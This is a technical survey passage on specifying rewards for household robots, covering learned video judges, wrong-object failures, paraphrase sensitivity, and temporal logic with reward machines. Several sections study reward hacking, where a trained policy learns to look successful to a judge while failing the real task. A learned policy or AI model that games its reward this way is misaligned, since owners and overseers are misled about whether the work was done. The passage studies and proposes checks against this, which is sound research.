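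*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second general model, trained on more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The progress made in a failed run is hard to measure, but it is easy to tell that a successful run of the same task was better. Robometer therefore learns from two kinds of label. It learns to predict progress in expert runs, where frame t of T is labelled t/T, and to predict which of two runs did the task better.

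Liang and colleagues measured how well the scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful runs, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Progress labels alone gave 0.31, and adding the comparisons and the failed runs raised this to 0.64. On a physical arm, 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward in the same test. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

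### Perceived and true success

All these robots started from policies that already succeeded some of the time. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which robots begin with random movements and learn from the judge's scores, without demonstrations or any other reward. The judge, also called SOLE-R1, compares recent frames with the start of the run, writes out what has changed and whether it helps, and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Its training data include examples of lost progress, made by inserting random actions into expert runs and playing parts of real videos backwards.

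Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success for each judge. Perceived success is the highest progress the judge reported in a run, averaged over runs. True success is the same average for the ground-truth reward. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has learned to hack the reward. If both are low, the failure is "signal-limited", meaning the scores correctly show the task is unfinished but are too flat or noisy to learn from. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed mostly through reward hacking, whereas SOLE-R1's failures were more often signal-limited.

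For a household robot, learning nothing is a much less serious failure than learning to look successful. The owner can tell when a robot hasn't learned to put cups away, but a robot that has learned to look successful will report that the cup is in the drawer even when it is not.

Robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5. Those trained with Robometer or RoboReward made almost no progress except on a few tasks in one simulated collection. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' results, because a judge may be good enough to improve a policy that already works sometimes but not to guide one that starts from random movements. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert runs, reward hacking increased substantially. Like Lee and colleagues' results, this suggests that judges need to be trained on many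 examples of failure.

Measuring true success requires a simulator or a person who watches the runs. Even a team that measures it can miss a problem if it checks only whether measured success is rising.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In an experiment close to the running example, Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CRITICHACK*, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A run succeeds if that drawer opens by at least 54 mm. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer opens less than that and the upper drawer, which starts partly open, opens more than 20 mm further. The simulator's exact state determines the outcome, but the judge receives only camera frames and the instruction.

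The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it five times with Robometer's success probability as the reward, and five times with the simulator's measure of completion. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's measure raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points, an increase too small to distinguish from no change.

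They then ran the policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm without further training. Each physical result in the table comes from 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
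| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer almost twice as often, and nearly three times as often on hardware. A team that tracked only the success rate would miss these errors and conclude that Robometer was working. The hardware figures are less precise, and the 14.2-point gap between the Robometer and completion policies has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

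Robometer's published training recipe did no better. It combines progress scores with a penalty for every step and ends the run once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, that success test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer runs and 73% of real successes.

Checking the judge's accuracy before training would not have exposed the problem either. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's runs was 0.850, which looks respectable. But when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539, hardly better than chance. This had little effect on the overall AUROC because only 17% of the failures were wrong-drawer ones. Luo and colleagues show that the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for each type of failure, weighted by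 each type's share of the failures, here 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Robometer apparently detects that a drawer has opened but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one.

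### Why training increases both outcomes

It may seem odd that training increases wrong-drawer failures when successes score at least as high. The explanation lies in what those failures replace. Fine-tuning methods commonly reward high scores and penalise the policy for moving far from where it started. In mathematical form, they look for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is its score and π₀ is the initial policy. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one.

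The solution takes only a few lines. Define a new distribution over trajectories,

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(τ) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π\*. The optimal policy is therefore the initial policy with every trajectory reweighted by exp(r/β).

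As an invented example of the effect, suppose 20% of the initial runs succeed and score 0.9, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.85, and the remaining 66% fail in other ways and score 0.3. Let β be 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial share | Score r | exp(r/0.5) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.90 | 6.05 | 1.21 | 38% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.85 | 5.47 | 0.77 | 24% |
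| Other failure | 66% | 0.30 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 38% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, and low-scoring failures become less common. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all runs, which is 0.497 here. Ranking successes above wrong-drawer failures does not prevent wrong-drawer failures from becoming more common.

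With β at 0.1, the shares become about 70%, 30% and less than 1%. But optimising harder can also reduce success. If the wrong drawer scores 0.95 instead of 0.85, success still rises at first, to 46% when β is 0.1, but falls to about 10% when β is 0.02, because the policy increasingly favours the wrong drawer, which now has the highest score. Luo and colleagues observed such a fall in a restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise that drives the policy.

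The formula treats training as a reweighting of the robot's existing behaviour. Real fine-tuning also produces new behaviour, so Luo and colleagues regard the formula as a first approximation for their main experiments. It should be more accurate in the restricted experiments, where the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings.

### Predicting and repairing the failure

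The formula needs only the initial policy's runs, so a team can use it before training. Someone labels each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and the judge scores them all. If the wrong-object failures score above the average of the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. For the drawer, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 on Robometer and all runs averaged 0.32, so the formula predicts the increase that occurred.

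A type of failure may replace only some of the other runs during training. Luo and colleagues' second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position and largely ignored its colour. A decoy stack therefore replaced a correct stack rather than a fumble, so what mattered was how Robometer scored decoy stacks relative to correct ones. Robometer gave higher scores to both near-red and bright red cubes when they came from the second of the two positions. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase only when the near-red decoy was used alone and placed in that position. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs, while in the other two they fell from 18% to zero.

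The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of them before training. This is good evidence, although it covers two tasks and one kind of failure. The check is also practical on hardware, where a person would have to label a few hundred videos instead of the 5,040 runs in one round of training.

The repair removes the part of the score that comes from moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, re-renders the frames and passes them to Robometer. A run that opened the upper drawer now looks as if it opened nothing. Training with this repair works about as well as training on true completion, as the bottom row of the drawer table shows. On the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared.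 A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moves, failed on the drawers because successful runs also nudge the neighbouring ones.

Re-rendering needs no human labels, but it needs the simulator's state, and the main attraction of a learned judge is that it works without that state. Re-rendering is most useful for training in simulation on many tasks that lack a trustworthy completion check. A robot learning in a real kitchen can't replay its run with the upper drawer shut. Re-rendering would also have missed the toy monkey held above the towel, because the monkey is the object that the instruction names.

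### Rewording the instruction

A task specification gives one verdict for each trajectory, but a learned judge also receives a written instruction, and its verdict can change with the wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 real-robot runs and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per run. Some paraphrases changed single words, others changed the grammar, and others switched between describing the action ("put the red cup in the middle drawer") and describing the goal ("the red cup should be in the middle drawer").

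Rewording alone could change the verdict on the same video from failure to success. This problem was common among general vision-language models and grew as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models and models that reason explicitly were not reliably better. Models trained specifically as robot judges were much more stable.

A model whose scores are stable across paraphrases can still be inaccurate. Robometer, one of these specialised models, could give the wrong drawer a high score under every phrasing. Even so, paraphrasing is an easy test that needs no ground truth, because a model that gives conflicting verdicts on the same run must be wrong in one of them.

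### The case for learned judges

The strongest argument for learned judges is that they are easy to reuse and cheap to run. A switch on the middle drawer works only for that drawer, whereas a learned judge needs only a camera and a sentence describing the task, so it can move to a new task the same afternoon. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) released an open model that takes ten frames, plus final frames from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success in about a quarter of a second, at a computing cost of about 19 cents per thousand verdicts.

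On new runs from a kind of robot that appeared in its training data, RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. On runs from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training, this fell to 78.2%, and its probabilities became much less reliable. The model it started from did slightly better there, at 79.4%, so the extra robot training did not improve accuracy in new settings, where a household robot nearly always works. Chen did not use RoboJev to train a policy, and Luo and colleagues' results show why its accuracy on recorded runs does not establish how well it would work for that purpose.

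Chen also asked a person to label 200 videos from public collections, and 65 were ambiguous. A better model might not be able to judge these either, because the video may not show whether the task succeeded.

The other main argument is that judges improve as general AI models do. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *D&A*, using general models without any robot training. They first show that asking a model directly for rewards can fail badly. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each step. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames.

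Their method, D&A, calls the model twice. The first call describes what happens in the video without the instruction, so the instruction cannot bias the description. The second call is given the description but not the video. It writes out what success would look like and scores each moment against that. At first the descriptions left out important objects, and the scores got worse. Memmel and colleagues fixed this by first listing all the objects in the scene, relevant or not, for the first call to use.

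With GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model, D&A had the best results on three benchmarks, including RoboRewardBench. On the test where Liang and colleagues reported a Kendall's τ of 0.64 for Robometer, D&A reached 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon. D&A's scores for ranking runs rose with the capability of the underlying model in all four model families that Memmel and colleagues tried, but Jeung and colleagues found that scale does not reliably fix sensitivity to wording.

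D&A also corrected a wrong-object failure on a physical arm. A policy told to put the fruit in the bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10% of the time. D&A gave the cone runs zero reward, and after about 90 minutes of training the arm succeeded every time. This is encouraging, although a cone and a banana are much easier to tell apart than two drawers of the same cabinet. Luo and colleagues' check could be used to test, with fairly little effort, whether D&A can tell the drawers apart too.

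For now, a learned judge is a reasonable source of reward for the first half of the cup instruction, provided that somebody labels the starting policy's runs by hand and keeps checking outcomes independently during training. It is poorly suited to the second half. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that exact distances are hard to put into words, so a judge that works from a description would have trouble telling 45 centimetres from 55. D&A also typically uses only eight frames per run, which are about 43 seconds apart if spread evenly over five minutes. The robot could come within half a metre of a person and move away again between frames. Using more frames would help but take more computation, and "never" applies to every moment of the run, including those between frames.

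## Tasks as conditions on a whole history: linear temporal logic and automata

A requirement that something never happen is a condition on the whole run, but a reward function r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. Often this is enough, because the state contains all the relevant information about the past. If the cup is in the drawer, the robot doesn't need a record of having put it there. For other tasks, the state lacks information about the past that the reward should depend on, and no choice of reward values can make up for it.

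### A round trip that rewards cannot express

Suppose the robot has to go to a shelf and then return to its charging dock. Jothimurugan and colleagues use an out-and-back trip like this as their example of a task that no r(s, a) expresses. To see why, let a hallway connect the dock and the shelf, and let the state be the robot's position and nothing else. From the dock or the shelf, the robot can only move into the hallway. In the hallway it can turn either way. The trip takes four moves:

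dock → hallway → shelf → hallway → dock

The robot is in the hallway twice and has to make opposite choices there. A policy that assigns one action to each state can't do that. If the policy instead chooses at random, turning towards the shelf with probability p, it completes the trip in four moves with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

Changing the rewards doesn't help, because in a finite MDP with discounting, every reward function has at least one optimal policy that assigns a single fixed action to each state. In the hallway, that policy either always turns towards the shelf and never gets home, or always turns towards the dock and never reaches the shelf. So for any rewards the designer picks, some policy that fails at the task is optimal.

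Adding a clock to the state would solve the problem in this particular hallway, because the robot should turn towards the shelf on its second move and towards the dock on its fourth. But if someone can delay the robot on the way, the time no longer shows whether it has been to the shelf.

### What Abel and colleagues proved

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the general question of which tasks a reward can express. They call a reward function Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. They take a finite environment as given, including its states and discount factor, and consider policies that assign one action to each state. A task can then take three forms:

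- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected total reward than every policy outside the set
- a partial ordering of policies from better to worse
- a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length

The theorem is that for each form there is some environment and some task for which no Markov reward function produces the required ordering. It does not imply that most tasks are inexpressible, or that any particular robot task is.

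The proof needs only two states and two actions. In a household version, a robot alternates between wiping the counter and wiping the floor, starting with the counter, and uses a red or a blue cloth each time. A policy is acceptable if it uses different cloths for the two surfaces. Let c_red and c_blue be the rewards for wiping the counter with each cloth, and f_red and f_blue the discounted rewards for the floor. In each round, the acceptable policies earn c_red + f_blue and c_blue + f_red, and the unacceptable ones earn c_red + f_red and c_blue + f_blue. The two pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

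This problem is milder than the one in the hallway, where no fixed choice of actions completes the task. Here, a designer who doesn't mind which cloth goes where can reward red on the counter and blue on the floor. The theorem matters when the reward has to rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. A policy's expected total is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and a linear program can solve all the inequalities together. They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were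 inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using this to detect when the state leaves out something the task needs.

### Adding memory

The obvious solution is to add the missing information to the state. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) resolved the two-state counterexample this way in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If the state records which cloth the robot used on the counter, the reward can be 1 for using the other cloth on the floor. The hallway example needs one extra bit to record whether the robot has been to the shelf.

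Bowling and colleagues work out exactly when extra memory is unnecessary. They start from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, then some function u gives each history a utility, and the reward for a step t after a history h can be

u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, but each one may depend on all earlier steps. A reward that depends only on the latest step exists exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Roughly, if one continuation is better than another, no earlier step may reverse that order. The cloth task breaks this axiom, because blue is the better choice for the floor if red was used on the counter, and the worse choice if blue was used there.

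Suppose the owner wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the robot comes too close to someone in at most 1% of runs. Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with a side condition like this can break the standard axioms too, so a single reward may not capture them, however much the state records. One alternative is to use several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the cloths, one reward could count uses of the red cloth and another uses of the blue, and the designer would require both totals to be above zero.

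Maximising the probability that a finite run satisfies a specification φ avoids this problem, because φ can serve as the utility function. The designer then needs the smallest record of the robot's history that still determines the reward. The whole history would also suffice, but no history occurs twice within a run and few recur across runs, so the learner would have almost nothing to generalise from.

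Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove observed in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that finding such a record by hand "requires considerable cleverness", and they automated it. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it within the last k steps. The designer writes this condition as a formula about the past, and their algorithm adds to each state a record of only the history that the formula depends on. Most later work uses the same approach, but with formulas that describe what happens from the start of the run onward.

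### Linear temporal logic

The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for stating properties of programs. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) is an introduction for roboticists. The basic pieces of an LTL formula are atomic propositions, each true or false at any moment. The cup task needs two: `stored` (the red cup is in the middle drawer) and `near` (the robot is within half a metre of a person).

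A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in it, so a run becomes a sequence of sets σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, called a word. Tumova and colleagues point out that there are several ways to produce the word. A program can record a set at regular intervals, or only when some proposition changes. "Next" means the next sample in the first case and the next change in the second. The examples below use one set per second.

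LTL combines propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies), and with four temporal operators. The definitions give the conditions for a formula to hold at position i of a word:

- A proposition p holds at i if σᵢ contains it.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both φ and ψ do.
- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
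- F φ ("eventually") holds at i if φ holds at i or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds at i if φ holds at i and at every later position.

The last two are abbreviations, with F φ standing for true U φ and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. A word satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

Pnueli's logic applies to infinite words, but a robot's attempt at a task ends. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work on rewards from logic now uses a finite-trace version, LTLf, in which positions run from 0 to a last position n. The definitions stay the same, but some formulas change their meaning. X φ is false at the last position, whatever φ is, because there is no next position. G F φ means on an infinite word that φ keeps coming true forever, but on a finite word it means only that φ holds at the last position, since nothing later can make "eventually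 φ" true there. F G φ means the same on a finite word.

### The cup instruction, clause by clause

"Put the red cup in the middle drawer" becomes `F stored`. If the cup also has to be there when the run ends, the finite-trace formula is `F G stored`.

"Never come within half a metre of a person" becomes `G ¬near`. The order of the symbols matters, because `¬G near` only requires the robot to be away from people during at least one moment of the run.

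"Within five minutes" is the awkward clause, because LTL has no clock. With one position per second, the designer could write `stored ∨ X(stored ∨ X(stored ∨ …))` with 300 nested X's. It is simpler to end every run after 300 steps, so that "eventually" can only mean "within five minutes". (Signal temporal logic has explicit time limits for this purpose.) The whole instruction is then

`F stored ∧ G ¬near`

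over runs of at most 300 steps. This is slightly stricter than the version of the task in which the robot has to keep its distance only until the cup arrives. The formula for that version is `¬near U (stored ∧ ¬near)`. The second `¬near` is necessary because "until" places no condition on its left side at the moment when the right side comes true. Without it, the robot could bump into someone at the very second the cup lands in the drawer.

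A few patterns cover many household instructions:

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | `G ¬near` | Never come too close to a person |
| Sequence | `F(shelf ∧ F dock)` | Go to the shelf, then to the dock |
| Strict order | `(¬stored U washed) ∧ F stored` | Put the cup away, but not before washing it |
| Response | `G(spill ⇒ F wiped)` | After any spill, wipe it up |
| Patrol | `G F kitchen` | Keep coming back to the kitchen |
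| Stability | `F G closed` | From some point on, keep the drawer closed |

The sequence pattern allows extra visits, so a robot that starts at the dock does not violate it. The strict-order pattern forbids the later event until the earlier one has happened. The patrol pattern needs an infinite word, for the reason above.

### An automaton for the round trip

Software can turn an LTLf formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the word one position at a time. Take the round trip with the safety clause added:

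`F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬near`

The automaton needs four states. It starts in "outbound" and moves according to this table:

| Present state | `near` is true | At the shelf, not `near` | At the dock, not `near` | Elsewhere, not `near` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outbound | failed | returning | outbound | outbound |
| returning | failed | returning | done | returning |
| done | failed | done | done | done |
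| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

"Done" is the only accepting state, so a finite run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in "done". The automaton can still move from "done" to "failed", because "always" covers the rest of the run, but it can never leave "failed".

Here are two runs in which the robot visits the same places in the same order. In run B, a person steps into the hallway while the robot is on its way back.

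| Step | Position | Label, run A | State, run A | Label, run B | State, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | {dock} | outbound | {dock} | outbound |
| 1 | hallway | { } | outbound | { } | outbound |
| 2 | shelf | {shelf} | returning | {shelf} | returning |
| 3 | hallway | { } | returning | {near} | failed |
| 4 | dock | {dock} | done | {dock} | failed |

Both robots finish at the dock with nobody near them, but the automaton ends in a different state for each. Its state condenses the robot's whole history into one of four values.

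Some tasks need larger automata. If the robot has to visit n places in a fixed order, the automaton needs n + 1 states, one for each stage of progress, plus a "failed" state if there is a safety clause. If the order is free, the automaton has to record which places the robot has already visited. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of visited places, so ten places require 1,024 states.

Tasks that never end, such as patrols, need a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite words and accepts those that make it visit an accepting state infinitely often.

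### Combining the automaton with the MDP

The automaton tracks the task and the MDP describes the surroundings. Their product puts the two together. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the MDP and q a state of the automaton. When the robot takes action a, the surroundings move to s′ with the usual probability, and the automaton reads the new label and moves accordingly. Writing δ for the automaton's table, the transition probabilities are

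T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

For the round trip, a move into "done" gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. This reward depends on the past only through q, which is part of the product's state. It is therefore an ordinary Markov reward in the product, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

The hallway problem disappears as well. With three positions and four automaton states, the product has twelve states, and (hallway, outbound) and (hallway, returning) are separate states. A policy can turn towards the shelf in the first and towards the dock in the second. If nobody gets in the way, this policy completes the trip every time, whereas the best policy without memory completes it one time in four.

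For a real robot, the full product would be far too large to write out, but doing so is unnecessary. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can keep the automaton's current state as one more variable and update it from the labels at each step.

### Reward machines

An automaton only accepts or rejects a history. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which also output a reward at each step. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states U, a start state, some terminal states, and two functions. Both functions take the current machine state and the current label. One returns the next machine state, and the other returns a reward. Any LTLf formula can be converted into a reward machine.

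The machine could give a reward of 0.1 when the robot reaches the shelf and 1 when it gets back to the dock. The robot can't collect the 0.1 repeatedly by hovering around the shelf, because the machine has moved to "returning", where reaching the shelf gives no reward. A designer who wants endless round trips can instead have the machine give the reward of 1 at the dock and go back to "outbound".

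Knowing the machine also lets the learner learn more from each step. Suppose that early in training the robot drives from the dock into the hallway and straight back. It has not been to the shelf, so the machine is in "outbound" and the reward is 0. But the learner can work out that the same move from hallway to dock would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the task if the machine had been in "returning". It can add this imagined experience to its training data. By the time the robot first reaches the shelf, it may already have learned how to finish the task.

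One physical step from s to s′ yields one experience for every machine state u. For each u, the program looks up the next machine state and the reward, and leaves the physical part unchanged. This is valid because the machine state does not affect how the robot moves. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from experience its own policy did not produce, as Q-learning can. Olivieri and colleagues, who credit the technique to a 2022 paper by Toro Icarte's group, found that it helps most when the automaton is complicated and does little when the goal is hard to find. Relabelling changes only the machine state, so it cannot produce experience of reaching the shelf if the robot has never reached it.

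### SPECTRL and DiRL

A different way to use the structure of a formula is to split the task into pieces and learn each one separately. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a small language for this, SPECTRL, with four constructions:

- `Eventually b`: reach a state where b is true.
- `φ Ensuring b`: do φ, with b true at every step.
- `φ₁ ; φ₂`: do φ₁, then φ₂ in the rest of the run.
- `φ₁ or φ₂`: do either one.

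In SPECTRL, the cup task is `(Eventually stored) Ensuring ¬near`, and the length of the run again sets the time limit. SPECTRL cannot express a patrol, because some finite stretch of a run is always enough to satisfy a SPECTRL formula.

The learning algorithm, DiRL, turns the formula into a task graph. Each vertex is a set of states, such as "the robot is at the shelf", and each edge is the subtask of getting from one set to the next while obeying the safety condition. Every path from the start to the final vertex is a way of doing the whole task. DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge, estimates how often it succeeds, and picks the path with the highest product of success probabilities.

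Suppose the robot can approach the drawers from the left or the right of the kitchen table. These success rates are invented:

| Route | Reaches that side of the table | Gets from there to the drawer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The left side is easier to reach, so a learner that treats the two sides as equally good subgoals will probably settle on the left and then struggle with the chair that blocks the way to the drawer. Jothimurugan and colleagues call this myopic learning. DiRL chooses the right side because it compares whole routes.

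The product is the true probability of success only if the second policy starts from the places where the first one ends. DiRL therefore has to work outwards from the start, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths, and train each new edge from the states that the best route so far reaches. The method doesn't guarantee the best overall policy, because the policy for the first edge learns only to reach the right side of the table and may tend to stop in a spot from which the drawer is hard to reach.

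The main test is a simulated warehouse of connected rooms. The robot has to get from region A to region B through either of two corners while avoiding obstacles, and one of the corners has no direct path to B. Harder versions chain two, three and four such legs. Jothimurugan and colleagues plot DiRL's success probability during training against those of up to seven other methods, including several that use reward machines, but do not give final success rates as numbers. The plots extend to 4 million samples for one leg and to more than 17 million for four. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe DiRL as scaling well to complex specifications.

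The warehouse robot is a point with two coordinates that moves at a chosen velocity, so these results are weak evidence about robots in kitchens. A simulated pick-and-place task is closer to the cup task, and DiRL did better on it than earlier methods with fewer than 400,000 samples. Collecting 400,000 samples at one per second would still take a physical arm more than four and a half days.

### Writing distances into the formula

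In LTL, `near` is just a name. Someone has to write separate code that measures the distance and compares it with half a metre, and has to write more code for each new proposition. In February 2026, Olivieri and colleagues proposed putting the arithmetic into the formula itself. For the cup, the designer could write

`G ((x − x_p)² + (y − y_p)² ≥ 0.25)`

where (x, y) is the robot's position and (x_p, y_p) the person's, in metres. A general-purpose solver checks the inequality at each step, and the rest of the formula becomes an automaton in the usual way. A new distance or a new target then means editing a number instead of a program.

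The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping the operators that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step, so the arithmetic can't directly express "the drawer is further open than it was a second ago". They argue that rewards seldom need such comparisons.

To help the learner find rare rewards, they combine the imagined machine states described above with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal. They tested this only in simulation, on parking a car and on Reacher, an arm. On the hardest parking task, only the combination learned a successful policy.

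The solver replaces only the code that compares numbers, so in a kitchen another program still has to find the person.

### One policy for many formulas

A policy trained on a product works for only one formula, because "returning" has no meaning in the automaton for a different task. A household robot that learned this way would have to train again for every new instruction. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead trains a single policy on many formulas and tests it on new ones without further training. The test formulas include random sequences of places to visit and avoid, nested combinations of alternatives, and tasks that never end. The environments are simulated, and one is a simple grid of letters.

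Cloete and colleagues build on a method of the same kind. Given a new formula, a program constructs the automaton, searches it for a path to acceptance, and writes the path as a list of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid. The policy receives this list instead of an automaton state. Because it trained on arbitrary lists, it can follow lists from automata that were not part of its training.

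PlatoLTL adds a way to handle propositions that contain numbers, such as "the gripper is at position (x, y, z)". Earlier methods divided space into cells and learned about each cell from scratch, which becomes impractical in three dimensions. PlatoLTL includes the coordinates in its description of each subgoal, so the policy can generalise from one position to its neighbours.

It also adds guidance towards each subgoal, using the potential-based rewards that Ng and colleagues proved do not change the optimal policy. For "hold the cup", the potential can be as simple as the distance from gripper to cup. For "hold the cup and be at the drawer", the obvious potential depends on whichever condition is further from being met, which draws the gripper to a point between the cup and the drawer, where it meets neither condition. Cloete and colleagues fix this by marking which conditions persist. The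 guidance puts the grasp first because the gripper can carry the cup to the drawer, whereas if it went to the drawer first, it would have to leave again to fetch the cup.

In their hardest environment, a simulated Franka arm had to pick up coloured cubes and bring them to given positions and orientations. Success rates were near zero without the guidance, but with it they ranged from 75.7% to 97.1% across the tasks with an end point. On simulated pairs of drones, the range was 84.4% to 96.2%. These are strong results for a single policy given formulas it had not trained on. However, the experiments used only simulated models of commercial robots. Cloete and colleagues leave real-world use to future work and suggest learned or uncertain labelling functions as a step towards it.

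### Learning the propositions from data

Li, Klassen and colleagues take that step in simulation. They point out that nearly all deep reinforcement learning from formal languages relies on a hand-written labelling function that reads the simulator's state. Their method, Ground-Compose-Reinforce, instead uses a modest set of recorded runs with correct labels at every moment. A network learns to predict these labels from the robot's observations. Given any new reward machine, the robot computes its own rewards from the predicted labels and trains on them.

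The method uses the same recordings to learn how close the robot is to making each proposition true or false. This requires 2n value functions for n propositions. The method combines these estimates to guide the robot through any reward machine, taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or".

One of the two test environments, DrawerWorld, resembles the cup task. A simulated arm works with two drawers and three coloured boxes. No recorded run involved more than one box, yet the arm learned to pick up all three in a given order. When it had to hold the red box up for as long as possible, it scored about 1,538, roughly twice the score of the best recorded run. It succeeded in 61% of runs at the task closest to the household robot's, which was to reveal the green box, opening its drawer if necessary, and lift it.

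For comparison, Li, Klassen and colleagues trained a network on the same recordings to predict the reward for whole tasks, without separate propositions. In DrawerWorld, the resulting policy scored highly by that network's predictions but close to zero by the true labels. Schroeder and colleagues found the same gap between perceived and true success with video judges. Learning the propositions one at a time avoided this gap in DrawerWorld, probably because the recordings contained many examples of an open drawer or a lifted box but few or none of a finished task.

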